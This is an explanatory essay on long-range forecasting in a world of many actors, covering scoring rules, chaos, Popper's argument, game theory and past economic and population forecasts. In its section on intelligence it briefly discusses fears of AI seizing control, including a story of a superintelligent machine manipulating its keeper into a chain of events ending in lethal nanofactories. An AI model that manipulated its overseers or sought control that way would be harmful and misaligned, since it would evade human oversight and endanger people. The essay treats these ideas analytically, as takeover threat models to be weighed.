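# Can anyone reason about the far future when many actors shape it?

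## What long-range forecasting and planning involve

Long-range forecasting means predicting what the world will be like ten or more years from now, and long-range planning means trying to bring some of that about. Governments do both when they set pension ages or sign arms treaties, and so do firms that build power stations to run for forty years. None of them controls the result alone. A treaty works only if the other signatories comply, and a power station is profitable only if its builders guessed right about rivals, regulators and customers. People disagree about how much anyone can know that far ahead, partly because they conflate several different questions about the future.

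Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for a grantmaking foundation, draws the line for long-range forecasting at ten years, though contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site on doing good effectively, note that nobody has settled on a definition. The far future starts much later, and writers put its start at different points. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) puts it about 100 years after the decision in question. The philosopher Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts it at 1,000 years and calls ten-year forecasts "medium-term". Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead, so anyone who talks about the far future is extrapolating from much shorter ranges.

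### Three different tasks

Forecasting an outcome means putting a probability on an event. In 1988 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked thirteen people how likely various states were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the declaration with a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. One of those states was North Korea, which tested a bomb in 2006. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after the 25 years were up, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

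A diplomat in 1988 would instead have wanted to know how much a security guarantee, say, or a trade embargo would lower the chance of a North Korean bomb. Forecasting the effect of an action in this way means comparing two futures, only one of which will happen. Observers can eventually learn whether North Korea tested a weapon, but not whether it would have done so under an embargo that nobody imposed.

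To plan, the diplomat also needs a sequence of moves, each chosen based on how Pyongyang, Beijing and Seoul responded to the last one, and the means to carry them out.

A person can have one of these abilities without another. An astronomer can forecast an eclipse to the second but cannot change it. A driver cannot predict whether there will be a crash today but knows that a seat belt improves the odds of surviving one. So a poor record at forecasting outcomes does not by itself show that people cannot foresee the effects of their actions, nor does a good record show that they can steer events. Tarsney similarly distinguishes two reasons for doubting that people can improve the far future. The "control challenge" is that even a perfectly informed person would lack the power to make a large and lasting difference. The "epistemic challenge" is that useful actions may exist, but nobody can tell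 them from harmful or ineffective ones.

Tarsney lists four conditions for an action that aims to make a lasting difference. The state of affairs it aims for must be better than the alternative, the action must make that state noticeably more likely, and the state must last once it arrives. The fourth condition, which is easy to overlook, is that the alternative would also have lasted. If a rival power would have brought about the same treaty five years later, a diplomat who secures it early changes only five years of history.

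### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it is specific enough to be wrong. Muehlhauser compares a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 with a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Anyone can check the first against census figures, but checking the second requires deciding what counts as reliable. Forecasters also have to state their confidence as a number. Forecasters who are right half the time judged well if they claimed 50% confidence and badly if they claimed 90%, but if they only said "likely", readers can't tell which they meant.

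The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all of the person's forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p.

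Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely. Tetlock and colleagues had 42 nuclear questions with a 25-year horizon, from 1988 and a second round in 1997. The event happened in 5 of them, a base rate (the frequency of such events) of 12%. Someone who wrote 12% beside every country would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with no idea which countries to watch. Their Brier score, where lower is better, would have been about 0.10, far better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A useful forecaster also needs resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. A low Brier score on rare events therefore means little until it is compared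 with a simple baseline. Predicting "nothing changes" would have scored 0.12 on the same questions.

If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the risk over a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues warn against adding the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or averaging them, which gives 1%. The correct formula assumes that the years are independent and the risk is constant, but governments can make both assumptions false. A near miss in one year may frighten them into safer habits or into buying more weapons.

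### Forecasts with an "if" in them

An unconditional forecast gives the probability of an event, while a conditional forecast gives that probability assuming something else happens. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. They asked each for the probability that AI would help bring the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and then which earlier events would change that probability. The experts' average was 17%. One of the earlier events was AI systems in some country doing something, by 2030, on the scale of freezing the assets of 1% of its people for over a year.

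The average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each condition is, must equal the unconditional forecast. As an invented example, suppose the earlier event has a 10% chance of happening, and the catastrophe has a 35% chance if that event happens and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The unconditional forecast for the catastrophe must then be 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 15% = 17%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional forecasts among its tools for finding promising policies. Such a forecast estimates how likely an outcome is given that one observes a policy being adopted, which can differ a good deal from how likely the outcome would be if one chose to adopt the policy. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight explains this difference in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with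 low levels, but taking vitamin D does not cut the risk nearly that much, because people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less.

Decisions by powerful people make this worse. Dynomight imagines a market on the risk of nuclear war, conditional on an American president ordering a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Any rise in the risk would partly reflect the danger of combat with Russia, and partly what the order revealed about the president's mood and what else that mood might lead to. Dynomight still wants more such forecasts, so long as people treat them like any other observational statistic.

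### One power or many

In a many-actor world, no decision-maker can settle the main outcomes alone. The opposite is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

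Bostrom counts a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine and even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else as possible singletons. A singleton could include a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does, so they could still disagree with each other even though the singleton had no rivals at the top.

These are the ends of a scale, and real arrangements fall between them. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which Bostrom describes as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, moved the world slightly toward control by a single actor. An empire with no serious rival would move it much further. Position on the scale also depends on the outcome in question, since a state may have nearly full control over its own pension age but hardly any over the climate.

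### Why people are harder to forecast than the weather

Long-range weather forecasts fail even without actors making choices. Weather is chaotic, meaning that it follows fixed rules but tiny differences at the start grow until prediction fails. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz encountered this when he repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather. According to the American Physical Society (APS), the machine had stored the number .506127, but Lorenz typed in .506 from a printout. Both runs used the same rules, with no randomness. *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013) recounts that the gap between the runs doubled about every four days until, sometime in the second month of simulated weather, they no longer resembled each other.

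An error that doubles every four days grows about a thousandfold in forty days, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more finely extends the forecast by only forty days. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found that systems that stay within bounds and never repeat themselves are ordinarily this sensitive to their starting state. Because such systems stay within bounds, a forecaster who cannot give the temperature for a particular day next year may still know the range it will fall in.

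Other people are hard to predict in a different way, because they act partly on their own guesses about what others will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope determine how it moves. A person may dodge or kick back, and will choose partly by guessing what the kicker will do next. The same entry describes a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits on the far side. If the fugitive finds a reason to prefer one bridge, the pursuer can find the same reason and wait there.

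The central idea of game theory, the mathematics of such situations, is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police hold two suspects and offer each the same deal. If both confess, each gets five years in prison. If neither confesses, each gets two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten. Both confessing is a Nash equilibrium because a suspect who switched to silence alone would serve ten years instead of five. Both staying silent would give each a shorter sentence, but it is not an equilibrium because either could go free by confessing.

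Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random with set odds. If the fugitive's three bridges were equally safe, each side would pick each bridge one time in three, and even an observer who knew everything about both sides would have at most a one in three chance of predicting the fugitive's bridge. Some games have several equilibria. In one of Nash's examples, two players each gain 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't, like drivers picking a side of the road. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

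So actors' aims can make forecasting easier or harder. If the players are rational, an outsider can forecast the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the prison terms alone, without measuring anyone's starting state. The number of actors is also a poor guide to difficulty. In a market of many small sellers, each can treat the rest as fixed background, and the analysis becomes about as simple as it was for the rock. A handful of large firms or states is harder to analyze, because each is big enough to provoke a response from the others. Unlike a storm, they may also hear the forecast and act on it.

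### Four positions

Some people think nobody can foresee the far future of a world with many actors. This is close to what Tetlock and colleagues call Radical Skepticism, for which they cite the economist Deirdre McCloskey and the writers Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth. Tetlock and colleagues present their own hypotheses as those of Moderate Meliorists, who think people can make useful forecasts decades ahead about some things that change slowly, such as national borders. Others think the far future is foreseeable only if one power controls it. This view draws on Bostrom's suggestion that such a power, which he calls a singleton, might be perpetually stable and so produce lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to change for a very long time. Guive Assadi represents the view that competition makes the far future foreseeable but pushes it somewhere almost nobody would have chosen, as does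 the economist Robin Hanson in a model of space colonisation that Bostrom cites.

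## The view that the far future of a many-actor world cannot be foreseen

Sceptics about long-range foresight start from the chaos Lorenz found in his simulated weather. If societies are chaotic in the same way, nobody can predict their far future, however clever the forecaster. But nobody has shown that societies are. The sceptics' other arguments, about future discoveries and crowds of unpredictable people, rule out less than they seem to.

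### Errors that keep doubling

Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present is off by a small amount, δ₀, and the error grows by the same proportion every year. After t years the error is δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the usable horizon:

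T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Better data makes δ₀ smaller, but T depends only on the logarithm of δ₀, so even a huge improvement increases T only slightly. If errors double every year, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, and data ten times better adds ln 10 / ln 2, or 3.3 years. Data a thousand times better adds ten years, and adding a century would require data about 10³⁰ times better.

In pinball, for example, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold every time the ball hits a disk, according to the blog post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. Twelve bounces multiply that uncertainty by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom grows to about two centimetres.

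A planner in a world of eight billion people would constantly face steps like this. AI Impacts, a research group, considers a story people tell about a superintelligent machine. The machine says something to its keeper, who then uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, and this starts a chain of events that ends in nanofactories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts thinks chaos makes the story ridiculous, because somewhere along the chain the outcome will depend on something no intelligence could predict.

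How much this matters for history depends on λ. If errors about a society double every year, the sceptics are right about anything more than a few decades away. If they double every 25 years, data ten times more accurate extends the forecast by another 83 years, which would make a good statistical office well worth funding.

Lorenz could measure the rate for his simulated weather because he had the equations and could run them twice. Nobody has the equations for history, so a researcher has to search the record for two moments when the system was in nearly the same state, then time how quickly they diverged. That is hard to do for the world as a whole, because events like those of 1914 happened only once. Some researchers have looked at narrower subjects. *Chaos in War*, a US military research paper, sets out ways to test historical data for chaos, including Lyapunov exponents. *Chaos As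 A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* instead uses simple models of competing states to ask, among other things, whether two great powers are more stable than several. It describes these models as "not empirically founded", so any growth rate worked out from them describes only the models. Political scientists have no agreed doubling time for errors about history, and without one the formula can't be used to work out whether the horizon is five years or five hundred.

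Forecasting errors probably don't all grow at the same rate, so details can become unpredictable without making everything a planner cares about unpredictable too. A forecaster's error about who will be prime minister in forty years grows very quickly, while the error about how many sixty-year-olds there will be grows slowly, because all of them have already been born. Two versions of history might soon contain entirely different people and still both contain cities, taxes and armies.

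The comparison with weather also fails because weather stays within a known range, while world output and technology have grown for a long time without settling into one. This difference helps neither side much. The long growth gives forecasters a trend to work with, but if the trend breaks, they have no known range to fall back on.

### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought he could show that history is unpredictable without measuring anything. His argument, from *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), has five steps, which the essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes in full. In short:

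1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that does for society what theoretical physics does for planets.
5. So historicism fails.

Popper used the word "historicism" for the belief that social science should aim to predict history, and can do so by finding its laws or trends. He was thinking above all of Marxism. Marxists said that communism was bound to come and that decent people therefore had a duty to help it along, which Popper himself had believed for a time.

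The argument depends mostly on step 2. As an article in Mises Wire, a libertarian magazine, explains it, anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge. A physicist in 1930 who could describe nuclear fission well enough to predict its effect on warfare would already have discovered it. Popper also gave a formal proof and credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing. Roughly, a person or machine trying to predict its own future results has to do the same work that produces them, so it can't finish the prediction before it has the results. Popper extended this to whole societies of people predicting one another.

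This is a good argument against detailed forecasts of any period long enough for science to change it. Someone planning for the year 2300 can't take account of a technology that depends on an idea nobody has had. But the step from 2 to 3 is weaker than it looks. In step 1, knowledge only *strongly influences* history, so new knowledge may barely affect some parts of it. Popper accepted this, writing that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may affect them. He also thought social scientists could test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions.

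Mises Wire also mentions the reply that a forecaster can foresee the general idea of a discovery without the details. H. G. Wells did this in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel in which aeroplanes drop "atomic bombs", three decades before Hiroshima. Wells knew that atoms contained a great deal of energy but not how anyone would release it. He got the weapon roughly right but was wrong about its political effects, which a planner would have needed to know. In the novel the bombs lead to a world government, but the real ones did not.

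The proof also doesn't rule out one member of a society predicting what another will discover. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, secretly worked out the encryption method that three academics made public in 1977. Colleagues who knew about his work could have forecast the academics' discovery. But such a lead usually lasts years rather than centuries.

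Limits are a better basis for forecasts of the far future. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power. If that grew by 2% a year, it would pass the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years, so either the growth will stop before then or people will be drawing on other stars. This forecast doesn't depend on what engineers will invent, and it could fail only if physicists turned out to be wrong about something very basic.

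*Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* argues that trends are a less reliable basis for prediction than physical laws. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because the law of gravitation will still hold then. A trend, however, can stop at any time. A child who is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two years will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. Max Daniel, a researcher, had asked why people accept climate forecasts for 2100 but reject long-range forecasts about AI. The essay answers that climate scientists rely on physical laws, such as those behind the greenhouse effect, whereas AI forecasters extrapolate from trends.

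That answer is incomplete. Governments can use physics to estimate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause, but not how much people will emit. Emissions depend on future batteries and reactors and on the decisions of a couple of hundred governments, which are the sort of thing Popper said nobody could predict. Governments still make climate policy, using forecasts of the form "if emissions follow this path, temperatures will follow that one". Daniel argued that planners for the far future could do the same, and Popper's argument doesn't rule this out. But they would need conditional laws that hold that far ahead, and outside physics they know very few.

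*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* holds that Popper's argument refutes Marx's theory of history but not Oswald Spengler's. Marx thought that changes in how people produce things drive history, so his theory depends on inventions. Spengler thought that every great culture passes through the same life cycle, whatever its people discover. Spengler may well have been wrong, but showing that would take evidence about cultures, not just the logic of prediction.

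Anders Sandberg made a broader reply in *Popper vs macrohistory* (2021), a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society. Macrohistory is the study of patterns across whole civilisations and many centuries. Sandberg argued that Popper's critique "overshoots its goal", and that there is a sense in which people can study both macrohistory and the long-range future falsifiably, by making claims that evidence could prove wrong, which is Popper's own standard for a scientific claim. The energy forecast above meets this standard, as would a claim that no empire will hold together for two thousand years. Sandberg's reply can't justify forecasts that are too vague to be proved wrong. Popper had already noticed that historicists excuse vague predictions by pointing to the predictions' importance.

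The difficulty of foreseeing discoveries depends little on how many actors there are. A world government could not foresee its own scientists' discoveries any better than two hundred separate governments can. It could, however, make the future more predictable by banning a line of research everywhere. In a many-actor world, if one country gives up a technology, someone else may still invent it.

### Does more intelligence help?

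The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that even something much cleverer than people would gain little when looking far ahead. They were answering the fear that AI systems will out-plan humanity and seize control. They accept that AI may come to process information far better than people do. But they say that long time horizons and interactions among large numbers of hard-to-predict agents make large real-life systems "chaotic", a word they use loosely, without claiming that these systems meet the full mathematical definition. In such systems, they argue, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns for anyone setting long-term strategy.

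Their main diagram, which they call a cartoon, shows how well anyone can predict an event at a given time horizon and how much ability it takes to come close to that limit. As the horizon lengthens, events become more uncertain and take more skill and data to predict. At some finite horizon, the system becomes unpredictable. Past that point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill to apply. Intelligence therefore helps most at intermediate horizons. *The Power of Intelligence* describes the two extremes in terms of tasks. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so a superintelligence could not do much better, and some other tasks are so hard that a superintelligence would be bad at them too.

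Barak and Edelman then imagine two ways a company might use AI. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its suggestion in terms a person can check, such as "sell this product at a loss to gain market share". A human chief executive makes the decision and can see later whether market share went up. In the second, an AI chief executive picks a long-term strategy that it can't justify briefly. The strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that is correct only because of an enormous tree of moves and replies, and the company benefits only if it follows the AI's instructions to the end. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games. The real world contains too many surprises, and one surprise can make most of the tree irrelevant. They admit they can't rule out an AI with superhuman gut feeling.

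They also offer some evidence about people. Sweden used to test nearly all its young men for military service, and economists have matched the results to the men's later jobs. The intelligence test gives a score from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5, and two points make one standard deviation. Some of the figures that Barak and Edelman reproduce are:

| Occupation | Average test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
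|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Chief executives of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Leaders do not come from the top 0.1% of scorers, as Barak and Edelman say they would if the ability to process information were the key to running a company or a country.

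### What the Swedish scores can show

The table shows who gets a job, not how much better a more intelligent person would do it. Boards look for several qualities at once, and very few people have them all. Suppose a board wants someone in the top tenth for both steadiness and persuasiveness, and that these traits are independent of each other and of intelligence. One man in 100 qualifies. If the board also requires the top 0.1% for intelligence, only one in 100,000 does. It will usually settle for someone less intelligent, even if more intelligence would always have helped.

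Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, found roughly this pattern in the same kind of Swedish data for 1.3 million men. The median chief executive of a large firm (one with assets over 10 billion kronor) was in the top 17% for intelligence and the top 8% for noncognitive ability, a psychologist's rating of traits like emotional stability and initiative. On a combination of intelligence, noncognitive ability and height, he was in the top 5%. Intelligence helped predict who would become a chief executive, but noncognitive ability had nearly twice the weight. Chief executives' average intelligence rose by about two-thirds of a standard deviation from the smallest firms to the largest.

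The scale also has a ceiling, because a 9 covers the whole top 4%. The table therefore can't distinguish the top 0.1% from other very bright people. Adams and colleagues found that 17% of large-firm chief executives were in that top 4%, about four times the share in the population.

Some of the study's other results support Barak and Edelman. For every large-firm chief executive, there were more than a hundred men in lower management who had a better combination of traits than the median large-firm chief executive but never got the top job in the seven years of the study. The traits accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay of large-firm chief executives, and for even less of the differences in how executives ran their firms. So being cleverer than other Swedish managers seems to help a bit, and much of what makes a successful executive doesn't show up in a test at eighteen. But these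 results are very weak evidence about a machine whose abilities lie far outside the range of the men tested.

### Chaos and skill

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if widespread chaos ruled out the predictions that planning needs, humans couldn't plan either, yet they have built railways and eradicated smallpox. To defend the argument from chaos, someone would have to claim that humans have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, so a greater intelligence would have almost none left to find. The post argues that there is no good reason to believe this, and that any case for it would also have to allow for the progress people still expect to make. It adds that chaotic systems can sometimes be made predictable by controlling them, as when fast vibration holds a double pendulum upright.

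A critic made a related complaint about *You can't predict a game of pinball*, which uses the bouncing ball to argue for limits on intelligence. The essay shows that nobody can predict where the ball will be after twelve bounces, but we can't infer from this how well anyone can play. The essay itself notes that players get better by avoiding the chaotic parts of the table and working on the predictable ones. Similarly, a casino can't predict where the roulette ball will land, but it makes money every year because the odds are slightly in its favour.

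This matters more when there are rivals. Barak and Edelman's diagram shows how close a forecaster can get to the best possible prediction, but a firm or a state only needs to do better than its competitors. A small edge, used thousands of times, can be worth a lot even if everyone's forecasts are poor. Their footnote on chess is also awkward for their argument. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a computer regularly beat computers playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that the human presumably had nothing left to add. Barak and Edelman would answer that chess has no hidden surprises and business is full of them, which may be right but is the point in dispute.

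The critics have shown that Barak and Edelman's conclusion about power doesn't follow from their premise about prediction. But someone could accept every objection here and still believe that no forecaster, however intelligent, can say what the world will be like in 300 years.

### What has changed since 2022

Several of Barak and Edelman's premises about AI are now out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers now use it to train their leading models to reason, write software and work as agents. Barak and Edelman also wrote that at least partial AI for short-term tasks existed in 2022, though it could not yet replace a software engineer. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes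 most of the code at the leading laboratories.

Barak and Edelman also expected powerful systems to come from training on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. They argued that training on long tasks would be hard because the system would rarely get a reward it could learn from. If each step carries a 10% risk of a dead end, only about 0.5% of attempts get through fifty steps (0.9⁵⁰). Developers have since got much further with long tasks than this calculation suggested, particularly in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the result and the system can try again from the same starting point.

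Nobody can restart a company or a country to try a different ten-year strategy, so AI progress has come mostly in work that people can test soon after it is done. Barak and Edelman classed such work as short-term and expected AI to become very good at it. Their claim about strategy over years is still largely untested. They also don't specify the horizon at which extra intelligence stops helping, so it is hard to say what result would count against the claim.

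## The view that some quantities can be forecast decades ahead

Moderates about long-range forecasting accept much of the sceptics' case. They don't expect anyone to name the prime minister forty years from now, or to describe a machine based on an idea nobody has had yet. But they think some subjects can be forecast much further ahead than others. Tetlock and colleagues looked for long-range accuracy in expert judgments about borders and nuclear weapons. Economists, demographers and climate scientists have more old forecasts to check, and their results suggest that a quantity is easier to forecast if it changes slowly, if it adds up many independent choices, or if physical laws constrain it. Each of these advantages has limits, which often depend on how people influence one another.

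### Slow change

A country can't replace its people, houses or power stations in a year, so many things will look much the same next year. Whether this helps a forecaster over decades depends on what happens after a shock. GDP growth usually returns to near its old average soon after a recession, while interest rates tend to stay wherever the last shock left them.

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, estimated how much of one year's departure from the average remains the next year. The typical figure was about a quarter for growth in GDP per head and nine-tenths for short-term interest rates. So someone who knows that interest rates are unusually high today can expect them to be high next year too. After 25 years, though, only 0.9²⁵, or 7%, of today's departure remains. New shocks during those 25 years fade just as slowly, so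 their effects accumulate and make interest rates hard to forecast that far ahead.

Lunsford and West tested six statistical models on ten economic variables in up to 18 countries, with about 150 years of data for each. Starting from 1918 with 48 years of data, they used each model to forecast a variable's average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward a year at a time, repeating the forecasts until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range meant to contain the true average 68% of the time.

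The simplest model treats every year as independent and forecasts the historical average. An autoregressive model lets part of each year's departure from the average carry over into the next. A random walk forecasts no change from the latest value and widens the range as shocks accumulate. The economists Müller and Watson developed the other three models, which isolate slow fluctuations in the data and differ in how long they assume shocks last. For each model, the table gives the percentage of outcomes that fell inside the 68% range in the median series.

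| Model | Variables that return to an average: 10 / 25 / 50 years | Persistent variables: 10 / 25 / 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 50 / 42 / 27 | 13 / 9 / 4 |
| Autoregressive | 70 / 66 / 54 | 55 / 40 / 31 |
| Random walk | 95 / 98 / 100 | 70 / 72 / 78 |
| Slow waves, shocks fade | 64 / 58 / 49 | 35 / 22 / 12 |
| Slow waves, shocks last | 77 / 86 / 92 | 63 / 61 / 64 |
| Slow waves, persistence estimated | 73 / 67 / 58 | 56 / 39 / 33 |

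Six of the variables, including growth, inflation and share returns, tend to return to an average. The autoregressive model and the last of the wave models were reasonably well calibrated for these six at 10 and 25 years. The random walk did best for interest rates, exchange rates and investment as a share of GDP. Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated at 50 years.

Results varied widely around these medians. When the random walk was used to forecast the persistent variables 25 years ahead, the share of outcomes inside the range was between 39% and 84% for the middle half of the series. In an earlier version with five variables, Lunsford and West (2021) reported that only a minority of series came within ten percentage points of the ideal 68%. There is also less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because many forecasts cover nearly the same years, such as 1920–44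 and 1921–45. The record for each country contains at most four separate 25-year periods and two separate 50-year ones, and the Depression and the Second World War hit most of these countries at the same time.

Even a well-calibrated forecast may be of little use. The NBER, an American economic research organisation, summarised the earlier version of the paper in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022), which gives 68% ranges for the United States over 2021–45. Growth in GDP per head would average between 0.7% and 2.3% a year, making Americans between 19% and 77% richer by the end of the period. Inflation would average between −0.4% and 5.1% a year, so prices could end up anywhere from a tenth lower to about three and a half times as high. A pension fund that guaranteed fixed payments would face quite different problems at the two ends of the inflation range, and there is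 a 32% chance that inflation falls outside it.

Lunsford and West also scored the ranges in a way that penalises both width and misses. For variables that return to an average, the autoregressive model's ranges at 25 years contained the true value far more often than the historical average's, but their extra width cancelled out the gain, so the two scores were almost the same (a ratio of 0.99). The autoregressive model represented the uncertainty more accurately without making the forecasts noticeably more precise.

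### The falling cost of technology

Popper's argument rules out foreseeing a discovery in detail, but the cost of a technology can fall steadily for decades through discoveries that nobody foresaw. In 2013 dollars, solar panels cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether people could have forecast costs from such trends without knowing anything about the technologies themselves.

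They calculated the average yearly percentage change in a technology's cost over the past few years and assumed it would continue. They tested this simple method on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, using only data from before each forecast. Because each forecast needed only six years of prices, they could make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead and compare them with what happened.

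If yearly changes in cost are a steady trend plus independent random shocks, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ is there because shocks accumulate. The τ²/m is there because the forecaster has slightly misjudged the trend, and the mistake grows with every year of extrapolation. With m = 5, the formula gives 5 + 25/5 = 10 for a five-year forecast and 20 + 400/5 = 100 for a twenty-year one. The squared error is ten times larger, so the typical error is only about three times larger.

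In the chaotic systems of the previous section, errors that double every year would grow 32,768-fold over the same fifteen years. More data also improves these forecasts much more than it improves forecasts of chaotic systems. With 33 yearly changes instead of five, the twenty-year figure drops from 100 to about 32.

Farmer and Lafond found that the actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because changes in one year tend to carry over into the next. But the errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, at least up to 20 years. Using 33 years of changes in solar prices, they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

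However, the study makes forecasting look easier than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Someone planning power stations in 1960 didn't have that record, and experts kept underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades. The method also requires a history of prices, so nobody can use it on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

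### When many choices average out

Having many actors makes their combined behavior much easier to forecast if the errors in the individual forecasts are independent. A power company may have no idea whether one household will buy an electric car but a very good idea of how much electricity a city will use. Suppose its forecast for any single household is typically off by σ = 20%. If the errors are independent, the forecast for the average of n households is typically off by σ/√n, which is 2% for 100 households and 0.2% for 10,000.

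Households also copy their neighbours, read the same news and respond to the same prices. Suppose any two households' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average then contains n terms of size σ² and n(n − 1) terms of size ρσ², all divided by n²:

variance of the average = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As n grows, the first part disappears and the second approaches ρσ². With σ at 20%, the typical errors are:

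| Households | Independent (ρ = 0) | Slightly alike (ρ = 0.1) | Very alike (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 6.6% | 14.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 6.3% | 14.1% |

Even a slight tendency for households to err in the same direction removes most of the benefit of averaging over many of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, any number of households will average out those errors no better than ten independent households would. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is two, and in general it is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. So it is more important for a forecaster to know how strongly households influence one another than how many there are.

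Forecasts suffer when the forecaster's errors are correlated, which happens when many people change their behaviour together in a way the forecaster missed. Correlated choices do no harm if the forecaster expects them, as when every household buys a heater in December and the power company knew they would.

### Population forecasts

World population should be a nearly ideal case for the view that some quantities can be forecast decades ahead, because it changes slowly and depends on the separate decisions of billions of people. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.28 billion people for the year 2000. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, put the true figure at 6.06 billion, so the UN's projection from about forty years earlier was only 3.6% too high. Of the later UN forecasts for 2000 that the Council checked, only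 the one from 1968 missed by more than 4%, and it was 7% too high.

Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) compared the UN's forecasts since 1968 with newer estimates of past population and found that most were within 1% or 2%, with none off by more than 5%. The estimates of past population keep changing, and the UN revised its figure for 1950 seventeen times between 1951 and 1996.

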